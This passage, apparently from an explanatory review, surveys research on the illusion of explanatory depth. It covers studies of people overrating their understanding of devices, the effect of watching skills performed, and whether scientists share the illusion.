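5. Read an expert's explanation and rate how well they had understood the item before reading it.
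6. Rate how well they understand the item now.

The last rating helps check whether people were only losing confidence as the session went on. If they were, their ratings should not recover after they read a good explanation.

People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items. Gaviria and Corredor cite a later calculation, based on two of the 2002 studies, that put the drop at 0.49 standard deviations. The average rating before explaining would then be higher than about 69 per cent of the ratings afterwards.

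Rozenblit and Keil also found that ratings fell much less for facts, such as the capitals of countries, and for stories, such as the plots of films. Ratings did not fall at all for procedures, such as how to cook pasta. This suggests that the illusion is more than general overconfidence, which should affect every kind of knowledge. People also overrated their understanding of natural phenomena such as earthquakes and tides, so the illusion was not limited to devices.

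Candice Mills and Keil adapted the method for children in 2004. Like the adults, the children overrated their ability to explain how devices work but did not overrate their knowledge of procedures.

### Why people judge procedures better

Rozenblit and Keil suggested that procedures are routine and easy to recall. Someone rating how well they know how to cook pasta can quickly run through the steps, from boiling the water to draining the pasta. The experimenter then asks for those same steps, so explaining them does not surprise the person. Someone rating their understanding of a zipper may only picture the slider moving up and the teeth joining. They may realize only when they start writing that they cannot explain how the slider makes the teeth lock.

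Keil usually explains the illusion in a similar way, saying that people have a rough idea of what kind of mechanism something has and mistake this for the ability to explain it in detail.

Everyday experience may also correct mistakes about procedures more often than mistakes about how things work. A cook who forgets to drain the pasta will notice the error, but someone with a false theory about a zipper's teeth can zip a jacket without discovering the mistake.

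The result for procedures shows that people could describe the steps about as well as they had expected, but not that they could carry them out. Someone who can describe how to cook pasta can usually cook it, but a person could describe every step of swimming or juggling correctly and still be unable to do it.

### Mistaking operation for understanding

Zemla and Corral attribute part of the illusion to people confusing knowing how to operate a device with knowing how it works. On this account, someone who rates their understanding of a stapler highly may be thinking of how to use it. Writing an explanation then makes them think about the spring and the other parts inside.

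In the first experiment, 329 students rated how well they understood how each of 41 devices works, without being asked to explain them. Half of the students saw an ordinary picture of each device, and the other half saw one with the parts exposed, such as a car with its bonnet open or a stapler in six pieces. The average rating was 5.37 out of 7 for whole devices and 4.22 for exposed parts. Ratings were lower with the parts exposed for every device except a spray bottle, for which there was almost no difference.

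A simpler possible explanation for this result is that students who saw unfamiliar parts realised how much they did not know and sensibly lowered their ratings. Zemla and Corral therefore ran a second experiment with no pictures, in which 381 students rated their understanding of the same devices. Before each rating, one group judged whether a statement about an unrelated mechanism was true, such as one about why scars heal. A second group judged statements about what things are for, such as alarm clocks, and a third judged no statements.

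The average rating was 4.84 after statements about mechanisms, 5.10 after statements about purposes and 5.11 with no statements. The last two figures are almost the same, which may mean that people think about use unless prompted to think about mechanism. However, the gap between the mechanism and purpose ratings was less than a quarter of the gap in the first experiment, so much of the effect of the pictures may have come from seeing unfamiliar parts.

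Other studies support the proposal. Adam Alter and colleagues asked some people how well they understood how a ballpoint pen works, and others how well they understood how its *parts* enable it to work. The second group gave lower ratings, and their ratings fell less after they had explained it. In a study of political policies, people lowered their ratings of their own understanding after explaining how a policy would work, but not after listing reasons for it.

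Silk-Eglit and Kurtz repeated most of the original procedure with 83 students, who explained a zipper and a hand-operated air pump. Some first rated their general understanding, as in 2002, while others rated how well they understood the physical workings. The second group's ratings fell much less, and for the pump the illusion disappeared. This suggests that many people in the original studies gave a fair answer to a different question from the one the experimenters intended. But the confusion also matters outside the laboratory, because someone who can use a pump may wrongly think they know enough to repair it.

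Silk-Eglit and Kurtz also expected that people would explain a device better after comparing it with similar things, but participants' own ratings fell further after the comparison, especially for the zipper. They listed other fasteners, such as buttons, Velcro and staples, but rarely considered how any of them hold things together. They may have realized from the comparison how much a good explanation would need to cover. Nobody independently scored the explanations, so they may also have been better than participants thought.

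### Evidence against the confusion account

Zemla and Corral list several findings that do not fit their proposal well:

- Rozenblit and Keil found that people gave higher first ratings to devices with a larger share of visible parts. If thinking about mechanisms lowers ratings, visible parts should have lowered them. Zemla and Corral reply that such devices, like the bicycle, also tend to have fewer parts and may really be easier to understand.
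- Alter and colleagues had people explain either why or how they do things such as drive a car, and then rate their understanding of devices. Thinking about "how" should have drawn attention to mechanisms, but it did not change the first ratings. One possible reason is that people described how to drive, not how a car works.
- In the original procedure, people saw a detailed example of a mechanistic explanation before they rated anything. They should therefore have known what kind of understanding the question was about.
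- Earthquakes have no function and nobody operates them, yet people overrate their understanding of them too. The illusion seemed somewhat larger for devices, but the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Rozenblit and Keil concluded that confusion with function was only a small factor.

The second experiment also leaves open whether thinking about mechanisms matters. The statements about mechanisms were harder, so students may have lowered their ratings because they felt less competent. Zemla and Corral suggest testing this by giving people difficult mathematics problems instead. If ratings of staplers and pens fell just as much, the effect would have little to do with mechanisms.

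Their account also predicts, unusually, that a person who understands a device's mechanism better than its purpose will give a *higher* rating when thinking about the mechanism. Such devices are rare, but one example is the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device whose exact purpose is still uncertain.

So the confusion probably raises people's ratings of devices, but it cannot be the only cause of the illusion.

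### Other people's knowledge and the effort of thinking

When people rate their own understanding, they also seem to count what they could find out or what others know. Zemla and Corral cite studies in which people thought they understood a phenomenon better when they heard that scientists understood it, or when they had access to the Internet. In another study, people thought they understood a neuroscience explanation better when it came with images of the brain than when it came with a bar graph of the same information.

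Gaviria and Corredor suspected that people also overrate their knowledge of things they feel they *ought* to know. In earlier studies, the two had found a larger illusion for topics that people considered more desirable to understand. For example, people overrated their understanding of inflation more than their understanding of the stock market.

A 2024 study tested whether people overestimate their understanding more when they have little chance to think. The 255 college students in the analysis rated their understanding of events in their country's history while holding patterns of dots and syllables in memory. Some students had harder memory tasks and little time. Neither these conditions nor the desirability of the topic directly affected how much students overestimated their understanding. In an exploratory analysis, however, students who did worse on the memory tasks tended to overestimate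 more. The harder tasks had also lowered memory scores, so memory load may have increased overestimation indirectly. But tired or inattentive students might have both done badly on the memory tasks and misjudged their understanding, so this result is tentative and needs further research.

Students who reasoned more carefully showed a smaller illusion. Researchers measure careful reasoning with questions that have a tempting wrong answer. For example, if soup and crackers cost $4.50 together, and the soup costs $4 more than the crackers, how much do the crackers cost? Many people answer 50 cents, but the correct answer is 25 cents. In Zemla and Corral's first experiment, students who did better on such questions also rated their understanding lower, but in the second experiment they did not.

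### Does explaining a zipper change what people think they know about snow?

Researchers usually assumed that people rate their understanding of a zipper lower after trying to explain it because the attempt reveals gaps in what they know about zippers. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* by asking people to re-rate their understanding of things they had not explained.

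In the first of three online experiments, 240 people rated how well they understood six devices, explained one of them, and rated all six again. Their ratings fell for both the device they had explained and the other five. The third experiment added snow, earthquakes, trade with China and legal immigration. People who explained one item again lowered their ratings of unrelated ones. For example, failing to explain a zipper could make someone less confident that they understood snow.

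In the second and third experiments, some people copied out a description of a room instead of explaining anything. Their ratings also fell, although in the second experiment the drop was only about half as large as after an explanation. People may lower a rating because they have had more time to think, or because they assume the experimenter has a reason for asking twice. The drop was small, about 0.10 standard deviations, but studies without such a comparison group may exaggerate the effect of explaining.

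The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported nine studies of a quicker remedy for overconfidence. People became less overconfident after briefly reflecting on how well they could explain something, without writing an explanation. Meyers and colleagues suggest that giving two ratings could itself account for much of such an effect.

Meyers and colleagues offer two interpretations of their results. People may have a separate illusion about each item, and failing to explain one may make them doubt the rest of their knowledge. Alternatively, the illusion may be general overconfidence. The second interpretation is hard to reconcile with the finding that people do not overrate their knowledge of procedures. Meyers and colleagues therefore suggest asking people to explain procedures, such as how to make chocolate chip cookies, alongside devices. If failing to explain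 a zipper also made people doubt that they could make cookies, the effect would look more like a general loss of confidence than the discovery of a gap in their understanding.

### The illusion of skill

People judged their knowledge of familiar procedures well in the 2002 studies, but they can overestimate how much they have learned of a new skill from watching someone else perform it. In a survey of 500 people reported in *Easier Seen Than Done* (Kardas and O'Brien, 2018), 72 per cent said that watching is the most effective aid to learning a new skill, and 12 per cent chose reading instructions.

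Kardas and O'Brien's first experiment used the trick of pulling a tablecloth from under a set of dishes. People who watched a video of the trick 20 times rated their chance of succeeding on the first attempt as 3.91 out of 7, while those who watched it once rated theirs as 3.12. Spending the same extra time reading instructions or just thinking about the trick made no clear difference to their ratings.

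In the next three experiments, people attempted the task. Each person first watched a successful performance either once or 20 times, without practising. In the dart experiment, some people made the predictions and others threw the darts. In the other two experiments, the same people made the predictions and attempted the task.

| Task and scoring | Predicted score after one viewing | Predicted score after 20 viewings | Actual score after one viewing | Actual score after 20 viewings |
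|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dart throw (0 to 100 points) | 34 | 44 | 27 | 21 |
| Moonwalk, as other people rated it (1 to 10) | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Tracing a shape with the controls reversed (0 to 100 per cent) | 56 | 68 | 48 | 49 |

In all three tasks, people who watched more times predicted they would do better, but their performance never clearly improved. Those who had watched the moonwalk once predicted their ratings fairly accurately, so people were not overconfident about everything. After dancing, 58 per cent of those who had watched 20 times thought they had done worse than they predicted, compared with 32 per cent of the others.

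Zemla and Corral describe how people who watched a video of a pilot landing a plane became more confident that they could land one safely themselves, even though a professional pilot called the video "100% useless".

Kardas and O'Brien think that viewers learn what the steps look like and wrongly assume that this is nearly enough to perform them. In another experiment, people watched the tablecloth trick with the performer cropped out. They saw the trick succeed as many times as people who watched the uncropped video, but watching it 20 times did not make them feel they had learned significantly more than watching it once.

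The final experiment tested what could correct the illusion. Visitors to a Chicago museum watched someone juggle three bowling pins 20 times and rated how much they had learned, on a scale from 1 to 7. They then spent a minute holding the pins without juggling them, writing a step-by-step explanation of the juggling, or reading about the pins' size and weight. Ratings fell from 3.06 to 2.23 among those who held the pins, but barely changed among those who wrote an explanation (from 2.74 to 2.69) or read the details (from 2.92 to 2.79).

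Writing an explanation makes people less sure that they understand a zipper, but it did not make viewers less sure that they could juggle. This makes sense if viewers had learned the steps and could describe them but did not know how the steps feel, because a description does not reveal that gap. The usual test for the illusion of explanatory depth therefore cannot show whether people overrate their know-how.

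Kardas and O'Brien allow that people who have watched a video many times might learn faster once they start to practise. The experiments did not test this, because everyone made a single attempt straight after the video. The illusion was also limited, as even after 20 viewings the museum visitors rated their ability to juggle at less than 2 out of 7. The main risk is that a viewer will attempt something dangerous or allow too little time for practice.

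### Are scientists exempt?

People's sense of how well they understand something often differs from how well they actually understand it. In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding*, Ylikoski (2009) uses experiments by Keil and others to argue that we should take seriously the possibility that scientists are subject to the same illusion, even though explaining things is part of their job.

Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) argue in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* that scientists usually believe they understand more than they do. One of their examples is Isaac Newton, who worked out in the 1690s which of three results with dice was the most likely: at least one six with six dice, at least two with twelve, or at least three with eighteen. The chances are about 67, 62 and 60 per cent, and Newton correctly calculated that the first was the most likely. But like a pupil who has learned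 only a procedure, he was wrong about why his answer was right. His explanation in words would have produced wrong answers for slightly different versions of the problem.

Shiffrin and colleagues think a mathematical model can strengthen the illusion of understanding, because a model that predicts well seems to explain well. They discuss linear regression, which fits a straight line to data and which most scientists use and believe they understand. The line can describe how two quantities vary together without showing that one causes the other.

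Simple averages can also mislead. In Canadian figures from the 1970s, French-speaking families had more children on average than English-speaking families both in Quebec (1.80 compared with 1.64) and in the other provinces (2.14 compared with 1.97). But in Canada as a whole they had fewer (1.85 compared with 1.95), because families in both groups were smaller in Quebec, where 85 per cent of the French-speaking families lived. A researcher who looked only at the national figures could easily come up with an explanation for why French-speaking families had fewer children, even though they had more both inside and outside Quebec.

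In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) questions whether incomplete explanations mean that scientists generally have illusions of understanding. All explanations are incomplete, and a scientist who treats them as provisional knows this. Heck also thinks formal models help to uncover illusions, as does preregistration, in which researchers record their predictions and planned analysis in advance. This need not contradict Shiffrin and colleagues, because a model can reveal a misunderstanding when its predictions fail but hide it as long as they keep succeeding.

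Heck's distinction weakens some of their examples. In one, scientists build successful models of aeroplane wings but admit that they cannot explain why the models work so well. Their understanding is incomplete, but they do not overrate it. Newton is a better example, although one scientist's single mistake is weak evidence about scientists in general.

A better test would be to ask scientists to rate their understanding before and after explaining something in their own field. The nearest evidence is a finding by Matthew Fisher and Keil, reported by Gaviria and Corredor, that graduates overrated their ability to explain topics from their own degree subject, but not everyday topics such as how Wi-Fi works. Training may therefore create an illusion of understanding in the area where people expect to be experts, perhaps because they remember having once understood the material. But the finding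 may not apply to scientists who use that material every day, since graduates may not have used it for years.

Science can succeed even if individual scientists have a shallow understanding of much of what they use. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, argues that science works because scientists learn to draw on what other people understand. A biologist can use a statistical method correctly with a colleague's help and have only a rough idea of why the method works. This reliance fails if the biologist mistakes the colleague's understanding for their own and stops asking for help.
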